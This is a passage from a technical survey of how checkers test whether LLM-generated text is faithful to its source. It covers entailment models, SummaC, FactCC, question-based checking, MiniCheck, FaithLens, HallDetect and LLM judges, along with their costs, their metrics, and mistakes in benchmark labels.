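A table contains few complete sentences, so the checker has to combine each value with its row and column headings before comparing it with the generated text. If the headings are "Bridge", "Closed" and "Reopening", a date under "Closed" supports a different claim from the same date under "Reopening". A blank entry for outdoor seating doesn't support the claim "The restaurant has no outdoor seating", because the field may never have been filled in.

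*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* includes a test on business descriptions that models wrote from Yelp data. A general prompt for checking texts against their source reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, the average of its accuracy on flawed and on clean outputs. The paper's own method, FaithJudge, reached 85% by giving the checker other descriptions of the same business in which people had already marked the errors. The method is useful for comparing models on a fixed set of sources, but a company checking text written from a new database entry would have no marked examples to supply.

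### Answers from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for passages related to a user's question and gives them to a model, which writes the answer. The passages count as source text, even though a search found them, because the model received them before writing. An external check instead searches for its own evidence after the answer is written.

Entailment only has to run from the documents to the answer. The checker also needs the question, because an answer such as "October" can't be checked until it is combined with "When should the repairs to the Harbour Bridge finish?" On answers based on supplied passages, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 85%, compared with 82% for the general prompt.

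An answer can pass this check and still be useless or wrong. If the search returns a notice about a different Harbour Bridge, the model may faithfully report the reopening date of the wrong bridge. A system can reduce this risk by separately checking whether each passage concerns the right subject and period. That second check would not catch the misprinted repair cost, because the misprint is in the correct notice.

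Sometimes the right answer is that the documents don't contain the information. If a user asks when the bridge opened, a model that has only the notice should reply that the notice doesn't give the year. No sentence in the notice entails this reply, so a checker that looks for a supporting passage could wrongly flag it. The checker has to read all the supplied documents to confirm that the year is missing.

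### Tasks without a source text

Some requests come without a source text, such as a request for a short story about a bridge or a question with no document attached. A checker can still compare the output with the instructions, for example to see whether the story is about a bridge.

The table lists what a check against the source should require for each task. "Source → output" means the source must entail the output.

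| Task | Direction of entailment | Permitted changes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Source → output | Omissions | Added or distorted detail |
| Paraphrase | Both | Wording and sentence structure | Changed qualifier or swapped roles |
| Formality transfer | Both | Tone and word choice | A guess that fills in something vague |
| Sentiment transfer | Both, leaving out the opinion | The opinion | Change of subject |
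| Text fact transfer | Supplied facts → output | The topic and its facts | A fact left over from the old topic |
| Simplification | Source → output, and the reverse for main points | Easier wording, loss of minor detail, explanations if allowed | Lost main point or qualification |
| Translation | Both, across languages | Language, and differences that its grammar requires | Wrong sense of a word |
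| Text from tables | Table → output, or both if every entry has to appear | Sentences built around the values | Value under the wrong heading, or a blank read as "no" |
| Answers from documents | Documents → answer, read with the question | Omission of anything the question does not ask about | Faithful answer from an irrelevant or incorrect document |
| Open-ended writing | None, because there is no source | Whatever the instructions allow | False statement about the real world |
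| Questions without documents | None, because there is no source | Any wording that answers the question | False answer from memory |

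## How the output is compared with the source

Most internal checkers split the output into sentences or claims and the source into passages, compare the two, and combine the results into a verdict. For a task that needs entailment in both directions, such as paraphrase, the same checker can run again with the two texts swapped.

The comparison is the hardest step. Early checkers used small models trained for the purpose. Many people now give both texts to a large language model and ask whether the source supports the output, but researchers still develop small checkers because they cost far less to run.

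### Dividing the texts

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers have usually trained these models on pairs of single sentences, so the models can go wrong when the first text is a whole article. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is not supported by the document. An entailment model given both texts whole put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

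The result was very different when the model compared the texts one pair of sentences at a time. The table gives the probability that each source sentence entails each summary sentence.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source sentence 1** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Source sentence 2** | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Source sentence 3** | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
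| **Source sentence 4** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

One supporting sentence is enough, so the simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest number in each column, which gives 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average of these, 0.67, is the score for the summary. Without the unsupported sentence it would be 0.985. If *e*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, the formula is

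score = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i</sub> *e*<sub>ij</sub>

A single high probability can be a fluke, so the other version of SummaC uses every probability in the column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 ranges, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score. On six collections of human-labelled summaries, this raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

How much it helps to divide the texts into sentences depends on the entailment model. With a model trained on a standard set of sentence pairs, comparing whole texts gave a balanced accuracy of 56.4%, not much better than chance, while comparing sentences gave 70.3%. Laban and colleagues also tried a model with extra training on VitaminC, a dataset of claims and evidence from revisions of Wikipedia pages. With that model, both approaches reached 72.1%.

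Better training can reduce the need to divide the source. Agarwal (2024), in *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*, trained models to read up to 2,048 tokens in one pass. For longer sources, Mujahid and colleagues scored each output sentence against the passages retrieved for it and kept the highest score.

Each part of the output should be no longer than the source passage it is compared with. When Laban and colleagues compared whole summaries with single source sentences, one model's balanced accuracy fell to 58.7%, because one sentence rarely supports an entire summary.

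Splitting sentences further into atomic claims makes little difference to accuracy. In *MiniCheck* (2024), with GPT-4 as the checker, splitting raised balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and the cost of the test from $107 to $212. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with ten checkers, and none of their scores changed by more than half a point. Splitting still helps locate the error in a sentence like output C, which mixes supported and unsupported claims.

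### Training a small checker

Training a small checker requires many examples, each with a claim, its source and the correct verdict. People label such examples slowly and often disagree, so researchers have looked for ways to produce them automatically.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, created training examples for a checker called FactCC by altering sentences from news articles. They translated sentences into another language and back to get paraphrases, which they labelled as consistent with the article. They also swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed "not", and labelled the results as inconsistent. In the bridge notice, for example, a program could change "cracks in two of its six piers" to "cracks in six of its six piers".

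The method produced about a million examples. Kryściński and colleagues used them to train BERT to read an article with one summary sentence and classify the sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the article. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the resulting model, FactCC, reached a balanced accuracy of 73%, compared with 51% for BERT trained on general entailment data. On the more freely worded XSum summaries, FactCC scored 54% and the entailment model 60%.

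Kryściński and colleagues attribute the XSum result to a lack of training examples that paraphrase several sentences at once. Another likely cause is that the names and numbers swapped into the training examples came from the same article, so the examples contained distortions of the source but no additions like the 1931 date. Additions were one of the most common errors on XSum.

A version of FactCC also highlighted the relevant passage in the article and the suspect words in the claim. With the highlights, people took 178 seconds to check a claim instead of 225. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

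AlignScore, a later checker, was trained on existing data instead of altered sentences. According to Agarwal, the training set combined 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase. AlignScore splits long sources into passages of 350 tokens, so each comparison covers much more context than a single sentence.

MiniCheck needed only 35,000 training examples because they were chosen to be difficult. About 21,000 were cases that earlier models had got wrong, taken from an existing entailment dataset. The other 14,000 were synthetic and taught the model to check several facts in one claim using evidence from several sentences.

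In one of the two methods for making synthetic examples, GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact in a claim, which support the fact only together. For "The Harbour Bridge closed in March", the pair might be "The council closed the Harbour Bridge on the day the inspection ended" and "The inspection ended on 3 March". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes every pair, and other versions that each leave out one sentence. The full document supports the claim, but a version without the date of the inspection does not. Because the two texts are almost the same, the model has to learn to detect what is missing.

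The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% across ten datasets, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4.

Later small checkers also use synthetic data, and some produce reasoning as well as a verdict. ClearCheck writes out its reasoning before it answers. FaithLens, the 8-billion-parameter checker by Si and colleagues, adds an explanation for the user. Part of its training rewarded explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict. FaithLens averaged an F1 score of 86.4 over 12 datasets, against 86.1 for GPT-5.2, a much more expensive model, and 80.7 for MiniCheck.

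FactCC, MiniCheck and FaithLens all return only two verdicts, so like VeriScore they do not separate *contradicted* from *unsupported*.

### Comparing answers to questions

Another early approach was to ask the same questions of both texts, since the answers should match if the summary is faithful. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced a checker called QAGS that does this. One model writes questions about the summary, and a second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.

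One example is a summary of a rugby report. According to the summary, Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season, but according to the report, it was Joel Moon. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" therefore has a different answer in each text, which shows that there is an error and where it is.

QAGS normally asks 20 questions. For *K* questions, with *a*<sub>i</sub> as the answer from the source and *b*<sub>i</sub> as the answer from the summary, the score is

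score = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>i</sub> F1(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *b*<sub>i</sub>)

F1 here measures how many words the two answers share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers. Its weakness is that a right answer and a wrong one can get the same score. Suppose the question is "Where did inspectors find cracks?" and the answer from the bridge notice is "two of its six piers". Output A gives "two piers", which is right, and output B gives "six piers", which is wrong. Both get 0.57 because each shares two words with the answer from the notice.

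On CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS did much better than counting shared words between whole texts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap measure. On XSum, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.13.

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared components for this kind of checker in *QAFactEval*. The results depended heavily on the question generator and on the step that decides whether the source contains an answer. For output C, the question "When did the Harbour Bridge open?" has no answer in the notice. A model that always picks an answer might return "3 March", which would make an addition look like a contradiction. Their improved checker scored 14% higher on average than earlier question-based ones, and combining it with an entailment model raised the score further.

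Question-based checking is slow because it needs several models. In Laban and colleagues' test on one graphics card, two question-based checkers processed 23 and 34 documents a minute, while SummaC processed more than 430. Small entailment checkers and large language models used as judges have since mostly replaced question-based checking.

### A large model as the judge

A large language model can check an output without special training. The user supplies the source, the output and instructions, and the model returns verdicts. In *HalluScan* (2026), the judge model splits a response into claims and decides whether each is supported. The faithfulness score is the share of supported claims, again *S* / *N*.

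A judge model's instructions determine whether its check is internal. HalluScan's judge is instructed to compare claims with the context it receives "and general knowledge", so its check is not purely internal.

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses a judge to filter out answers that their source text does not support. It stores the exact passage that the model used to write each answer and gives the judge that passage, which avoids a second search that might find only a similar one. The judge lists the supported and unsupported claims and gives a score from 0 to 1. By default, the toolkit rejects answers that score below 0.7.

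If that score reflects the share of supported claims, an answer with ten claims could pass with three of them unsupported. Someone checking a summary before publication would want a stricter limit. *CuratorKIT* also recommends using a different, usually stronger, model as the judge, because models tend to score their own output leniently.

### HallDetect from input to verdict

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system that performs all four steps and is designed to run on a single consumer graphics card. A language model extracts the claims, and a much smaller entailment model, with 435 million parameters, judges them.

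The language model receives only the output. It lists up to four claims per sentence and at most ten in total, so some claims in a long summary may go unchecked. Its instructions are to copy each claim exactly, even if the claim seems wrong, so that it does not correct a mistake before the check.

HallDetect then divides the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 groups of sentences. This gives at most 31 passages to compare with each claim. Large passages can support a claim that draws on distant sentences, while small ones can reveal a contradiction that the entailment model would miss in a longer text.

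The limit of 31 stays the same for longer sources, but the passages get longer. A sixteenth of a 32,000-token report is about 2,000 tokens, and HallDetect truncates any passage longer than the entailment model's limit.

For each claim *c*, HallDetect finds the passage that supports it most strongly and, separately, the passage that contradicts it most strongly. With *k* standing for a passage, the claim's score is

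score(*c*) = max<sub>k</sub> *P*(entailment | *k*, *c*) − max<sub>k</sub> *P*(contradiction | *k*, *c*)

A score near 1 means strong support and a score near −1 means strong contradiction. If no passage is relevant to the claim, both probabilities are low and the score is close to 0. The score can also be close to 0 if one passage supports the claim and another contradicts it, so checking the two probabilities helps tell these cases apart.

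The final score for *n* claims is one minus the geometric mean of their scores:

final score = 1 − (score(*c*<sub>1</sub>) × … × score(*c*<sub>n</sub>))<sup>1/n</sup>

If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect sets the final score to 1. It flags an output when the final score is at least 0.5, so a high score means a likely hallucination. (The paper's ethics section describes a high score as a sign of consistency, which is the wrong way round.)

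The Harbour Bridge notice has only two sentences, so the five scales produce three different passages (the whole notice and each sentence). The table uses invented probabilities to show how outputs A, B and C might score.

| Output | Claim | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | Claim score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Harbour Bridge closed in March. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
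| | Inspectors found cracks in two piers. | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.91 | |
| B | The Harbour Bridge closed in March. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1 |
| | Inspectors found cracks in six piers. | 0.08 | 0.88 | −0.80 | |
| C | The Harbour Bridge closed in March. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| | The Harbour Bridge opened in 1931. | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | |

HallDetect passes A and flags B and C. The probabilities also distinguish the contradiction in B from the unsupported addition in C.

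### Choosing a rule for combining scores

Suppose an output has three claims with scores of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.10. The third has almost no support, but whether the output passes depends on how the checker combines the scores.

| Rule | Combined support | Result if 0.5 is the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.61 | Passes |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | Flagged, with a final score of 0.58 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | Flagged |

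With the arithmetic mean, two good claims can make up for a bad one. The minimum depends only on the worst claim. The geometric mean falls in between, because multiplying by a small number pulls the result down sharply.

A single low-scoring claim affects the geometric mean less as the output gets longer. If the 1931 date appeared in a summary with nine other claims that each scored 0.95, the final score would be only 0.31, and HallDetect would pass the summary. But if the date's own score were −0.01 instead of 0.04, the final score would be 1. A difference that small could easily be noise in the entailment model's estimates, yet it would determine whether the user learned of the addition.

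Taking the minimum avoids this, but it makes false alarms more common in long outputs. If a checker wrongly flagged 3% of supported claims and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 26%, of faithful summaries with ten claims.

HallDetect's results reflect its bias toward flagging too much. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, it caught at least 96% of the flawed ones with each of the three language models used for extraction, but between 36% and 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. The same entailment model, reading each article and summary whole, caught only 52% of the flawed summaries, but only 17% of those it flagged were faithful. On summaries of dialogue, almost four in five of HallDetect's flags were wrong.

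Oukelmoun and colleagues did not separately test splitting the claims and dividing the source, so it isn't clear which of them improved detection. They also did not compare HallDetect with SummaC or MiniCheck, the methods most similar to it.

### Where each step goes wrong

A claim extracted from a text may contain a pronoun without the sentence that explains what it refers to. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe this as the main weakness of their system, because it leads to false contradictions. Their prompt asks for claims that are copied exactly and understandable on their own, but a sentence with a pronoun often can't be both.

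Replacing the pronoun means rewording the claim, which can change its meaning. If the rewording turns "Repairs will finish in October" into "Repairs should finish in October", the claim will match the notice and the check will miss the overstatement in the output. *MiniCheck* had GPT-4 rewrite claims to include missing context, and this did not improve the accuracy of any of the eight checkers tested. One reason may be that the source often makes the missing context clear.

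**Dividing the source.** The notice fully supports output D, "Repairs to the Harbour Bridge will cost £4.2 million". But it names the bridge in one sentence and gives the cost in another, so a checker that compares the output with single sentences may find no support. HallDetect avoids this problem for short sources by including the whole text as one of its passages.

*MiniCheck* gives a harder example from a television discussion about airline delays. One speaker reports that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control. Another replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A summary states that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The second speaker accepts the point about weather, but a checker can only detect this by reading the reply together with the earlier remark.

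**Arithmetic.** The notice reports cracks in two of six piers, so a summary could correctly state that inspectors reported no cracks in the other four. To confirm this, a checker has to subtract two from six, because "four" appears nowhere in the notice. A small classifier produces its probability without writing out any steps, while a large judge can write out the subtraction or use a calculator, which makes its verdict easier to verify.

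The comparison needs a clear rule for rounded numbers. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, one of two judges, often marked claims as false because they rounded a number from the table. The researchers changed the prompt to allow minor rounding differences. A loose rule could let real errors through, so it is safer to accept only correctly rounded figures. For the £4.2 million repairs, "about £4 million" would then pass, but "about £5 million" would not.

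**Negation.** "The bridge is not open" means much the same as "The bridge is closed", but checkers often score such pairs differently. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite summaries with negations that kept the meaning, and measured how the scores changed. UniEval, a checker that also rates qualities such as fluency, handled these rewrites badly in science fiction, law and computer science. MiniCheck's scores barely changed after most other harmless edits, but it had trouble with negations, especially in legal texts.

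The training data may sometimes be the cause. In FactCC's training examples, adding "not" to a sentence always made it wrong. A model trained on them could learn to treat the word itself as a sign of an error. Mujahid and colleagues did not test FactCC, so this is only a possible explanation.

### What a check costs

*MiniCheck* measured the cost of checking about 13,000 claims, and Si and colleagues did the same for 1,200. The table converts their figures to the cost per 1,000 claims. For the small checkers, both studies assumed that a graphics card costs $0.80 an hour.

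| Checker | Type | Cost per 1,000 claims | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Small | $0.02 | *MiniCheck* |
| MiniCheck | Small | $0.02 | *MiniCheck* |
| SummaC | Small | $0.07 | *MiniCheck* |
| QAFactEval | Small, question-based | $0.14 | *MiniCheck* |
| GPT-4 | Large judge | $8 | *MiniCheck* |
| GPT-4, after splitting claims | Large judge | $16 | *MiniCheck* |
| FaithLens | Small | $0.08 | Si and colleagues |
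| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | Large judge | $1 | Si and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Large judge | $13 | Si and colleagues |
| o1 | Large judge | $117 | Si and colleagues |

The two studies used different texts and prices, so comparisons are most reliable within each study. In both, the small checker came close to the best large judge at less than a hundredth of the cost. An inexpensive large judge can also do well, as DeepSeek's F1 score was only two points below FaithLens's.

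At these rates, checking a ten-claim summary with GPT-5.2 would cost about 13 cents, so someone who checks a few documents a day has little reason to choose a small model on price. A company that checks a million such summaries a day would pay about $128,000 a day for GPT-5.2 and about $830 for FaithLens. It could also run the small checker on everything and send only the doubtful claims to a large judge, but errors that the small checker passed would then never reach the judge.

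Efficiency depends on the number of model calls as well as the computation each one takes. A judge that checks ten claims separately reads the source ten times, but it can also check them all in one call. HallDetect never gives the source to a large model, but its small model may need to make 310 comparisons to check ten claims. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not measure running times, and they acknowledge that a single call to a model that reads the whole source might be more efficient.

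## How far the verdicts can be trusted

To test a checker, researchers give it claims that people have already compared with the source, then count how often its verdicts match theirs. Many of the scores in earlier sections are balanced accuracies. *MiniCheck* calculates balanced accuracy as

½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

TP is the number of supported claims the checker passes, and FN is the number it wrongly flags. TN is the number of unsupported claims it flags, and FP is the number it wrongly passes. Claims that contradict the source count as unsupported here.

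If 90% of the claims in a test are supported, a checker that passes everything is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, because it gets every supported claim right and every unsupported claim wrong.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, but *MiniCheck* notes that most statements language models generate are correct. A checker's flags are therefore less reliable than its score suggests.

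Suppose 5% of claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 75% of them and clears 80% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 77.5%, slightly above the 75.3% that GPT-4 reached in *MiniCheck*. The table shows the results for 2,000 claims.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported** | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| **Supported** | 380 | 1,520 | 1,900 |
| **Total** | 455 | 1,545 | 2,000 |

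Only 75 of the 455 flags are correct, or about 16%. An editor checking a 20-claim summary would see four or five flags, and on average fewer than one would be a real error.

A pass is more informative, because 5% of all the claims were unsupported, compared with 1.6% of those that passed (25 of 1,545).

If *p* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *r* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then

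share of flags that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the same checker and a *p* of 40%, 71% of the flags would be right. A test collection with many errors can therefore make a checker's flags look much more reliable than they will be on good summaries. When *p* is 5%, half the flags would be right only if the checker wrongly flagged about 4% of supported claims instead of 20%.

Some checkers score each claim, and a user can make them less strict by moving the cut-off. This may not help much, because *MiniCheck* found that most checkers give scores near the top or bottom of the scale, so a small move changes few verdicts.

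### The newest scores

TRUE (2022) and LLM-AggreFact (2024) combine existing human-labelled datasets so that researchers can compare checkers on several kinds of text. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the collection now has 11 datasets, one more than when *MiniCheck* introduced it. Its datasets include news summaries, meeting summaries and answers to search queries.

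Si and colleagues published scores in December 2025 on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer, where the checker has to combine several facts. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The table gives the overall average and the scores on three of the 12 datasets.

| Checker | All 12 datasets | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries | Meeting summaries |
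|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 86.3 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 62.3 | 74.9 | 76.9 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 45.7 | 68.0 | 76.5 |

GPT-5.2 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on the same examples, so large models have become better checkers. These scores can't be compared with the balanced accuracies from 2024, because both the measure and the examples have changed.

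The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of text. DeepSeek scored below GPT-5.2 overall but almost 12 points above it on meeting summaries, so someone checking minutes might choose a different model from someone checking news. But each dataset contributed only about 100 examples, so a gap of a few points on one dataset could be chance.

### Mistakes in the human labels

These scores treat the human labels as correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models checked every example. Two of the researchers then reviewed each case where at least one model disagreed with the human label and three other models judged that model's reasoning sound.

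A review of 344 cases in which a model gave a well-reasoned objection to a human label found that the label was wrong in 117 and debatable in 159. The model was clearly wrong in the other 68, about one in five.

The wrong labels made up 6.7% of the whole sample and the debatable ones 9.1%. The true shares may be higher, since nobody reviewed the labels that all four models had agreed with. Seo and colleagues had already removed about 42% of the original examples because a model judged the claims too unclear to check on their own. One of these was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't identify what "this" is.

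Correcting the wrong labels and removing the debatable cases moved MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine checkers, behind three larger models that it had appeared to beat or match. A small lead on a test that hasn't been cleaned in this way is therefore weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

### When the source only suggests the claim

Seo and colleagues sorted the debatable cases by the main reason for doubt. The table adds an example of each type for the Harbour Bridge notice.

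| Type | Share | Reason for the doubt | Example claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | The source is incomplete or only hints at the claim | The bridge closed because it was unsafe. |
| Linguistic | 30% | The wording has more than one reasonable meaning | The council expects repairs to finish in October. |
| Knowledge | 20% | The reader needs a fact that is not in the source | The bridge closed in spring. |
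| Numerical | 10% | The verdict depends on how precise a number has to be | Repairs will cost about £4 million. |

The first example is harder to judge than it looks. According to the notice, the bridge closed "after inspectors found cracks in two of its six piers". The notice doesn't state that the cracks were the reason or that anybody thought the bridge was dangerous, though most readers would conclude both. The council might have closed the bridge as a precaution while engineers worked out whether it was safe, or because the repair crews needed the road.

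Under Rashkin and colleagues' test, the claim passes if a typical reader would agree that "according to the notice, the bridge closed because it was unsafe". Reasonable people could disagree about this, so neither verdict would be clearly wrong. An editor can avoid the problem by restoring the source's wording, "closed after inspectors found cracks", which is worth doing if the text might be used in a dispute over who was responsible for the cracks.

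In one real case from a football report, a claim mentioned the "Red Devils" and the source mentioned "United". A model treated both as names for Manchester United and passed the claim, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname might not have passed it.

### FaithBench and its grey areas

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave annotators labels for such cases. An error is "questionable" if people could reasonably disagree about whether it is one. It is "benign" if it is clearly absent from the source but supported by common sense, logic or knowledge of the world, so that a reader would accept it. Everything else that departs from the source is "unwanted". The claim that the bridge was unsafe would probably be questionable, and the 1931 opening date in output C could be benign.

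An annotator can't call the 1931 date benign without knowing it is true, so the label depends on outside evidence, even though the benchmark is meant to test faithfulness to a source.

Bao and colleagues chose difficult material. They ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models from Vectara's leaderboard and kept articles whose summaries often caused the detectors to disagree. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then labelled 660 summaries of 66 passages.

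Even the specialists' agreement was sometimes no better than chance in the first round, when they worked alone. After they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.748 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only the summaries labelled consistent or unwanted. It was 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third category and benign ones counted as consistent.

Which labels count as errors also affects how faithful a model looks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted errors in 49% of its summaries, which put it fourth of the ten models. When questionable and benign errors were counted too, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh. These rates apply only to difficult passages and would be much lower on ordinary ones.

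The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 45%, which is worse than guessing. Some of the detectors were used to select the summaries, which lowered the scores by concentrating the test on cases that confused them. The scoring also lowered them by counting benign additions as acceptable, so a detector could lose marks for flagging a real addition to the source.

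### Showing the judge what people decided

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested its FaithJudge method on summaries too, using an expanded set of 75 FaithBench articles. When checking a summary, the judge also received the other nine summaries of the same article, with the annotators' labels and marked passages.

With ordinary instructions, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8%, the best result of any method without examples. With the nine annotated summaries as examples, it reached 84.0%. That figure is the average of the share of summaries with unwanted errors that it flagged (322 of 396, or 81.3%) and the share of consistent summaries that it passed (176 of 203, or 86.7%).

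This test left out the benign and questionable summaries, so it was easier than FaithBench's own test. When the judge checked them, it passed 50 of the 84 benign summaries and 29 of the 67 questionable ones.

The examples probably helped by showing the judge what the annotators counted as an error. They may also have revealed some answers, because different models can make the same mistake about the same article. The gain varied widely between small judges. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.9% with the examples and at most 57.9% without them, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.8% with them and at most 60.9% without.

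Seo and colleagues tried a version that also works for new documents. It uses the same nine worked examples in every prompt, and it improved 11 of the 12 language models they tested. A user could write a few examples to show how the checker should treat rounded numbers, implied causes and background knowledge.

### Averaging bias

Most benchmarks count a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. But many collect only one label per summary, and an annotator who finds four supported sentences and one unsupported one may still label the summary faithful. *Averaging Bias* tested whether annotators do this.

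The study used five language models as judges: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each judge marked every sentence in four benchmarks as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). The study then took either the minimum of each summary's marks, which follows the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit.

If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should match the minimum more closely than the mean. The table shows the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, and the number of judges for which the mean matched better.

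| Benchmark | Summaries or other texts | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean matched better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The gaps on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm are tiny, but a simulation showed that the gap can be small even when annotators average often. On AggreFact-CNN, the mean would lead by only 0.03 even if annotators had averaged in 60% of cases.

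The researchers also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on AggreFact-CNN, 40% on AggreFact-Other, 7% on DiverSumm and 14% on HaluEval. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of them from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Flagged sentences reviewed | Confirmed unfaithful | Faithful | Unclear |
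|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 13 | 10 (77%) | 3 | 0 |
| AggreFact-Other | 28 | 22 (79%) | 0 | 6 |
| DiverSumm | 10 | 5 (50%) | 2 | 3 |
| HaluEval | 27 | 24 (89%) | 1 | 2 |

Between 50% and 89% of the reviewed sentences therefore contained real errors, although their summaries had been labelled faithful. These percentages apply only to sentences that all five judges had flagged, so they do not mean that most summaries labelled faithful contain errors.

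The same pattern appeared within single sentences. The researchers split more than 10,000 human-labelled sentences into atomic claims, about five per sentence, and the mean matched the labels better in all ten comparisons. They then reviewed 20 sentences that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a claim, and confirmed an error in nine. In one of the nine, sales tax collection had "increased by 40%", but according to the source it stood at 40%, up from 32% at the same point a year earlier.

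### How strong the evidence for averaging is

The review is convincing evidence that some summaries labeled "faithful" contain errors. The correlations are weaker evidence that annotators average over sentences, partly because a judge's mistakes distort the minimum sentence score more than the mean. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a faithful ten-sentence summary, the mean drops from 1 to 0.9 but the minimum drops from 1 to 0.

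The study allows for this by calculating how many mistakes a judge can make before the comparison becomes unreliable. The limit is 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, with no limit on the other two benchmarks. Every judge's estimated error rate was below the limit. The main text reports that the full margins of error were also below it, but the appendix contradicts this with, for example, a margin of 5% to 23% for Qwen3-4B on AggreFact-CNN.

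The two benchmarks on which all five judges agreed have other problems. Much of AggreFact-Other consists of answers and other non-summary texts, and 54% of the sentences sampled from it were fragments or too unclear to label. In HaluEval, the 10,000 "faithful" summaries are the original reference summaries, and the other 10,000 are versions with hallucinations. Those labels seem to come from how the dataset was made, so they are weak evidence of how annotators judge a whole summary.

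The manual review was also small, and the researchers who ran the study did the annotation themselves. The annotation page hid the judges' verdicts, but annotators labeled only the flagged sentences, so they could have guessed that the judges had objected to those sentences.

### Why a lenient checker can score better

Wrong labels distort the test, whatever their cause. Suppose a summary contains nine supported claims and one unsupported claim, that inspectors found cracks in six piers, and an annotator labels the summary faithful. A strict checker flags the summary, and the benchmark counts this as a false alarm. A checker that averages its scores across claims passes the summary and gets credit for a correct verdict.

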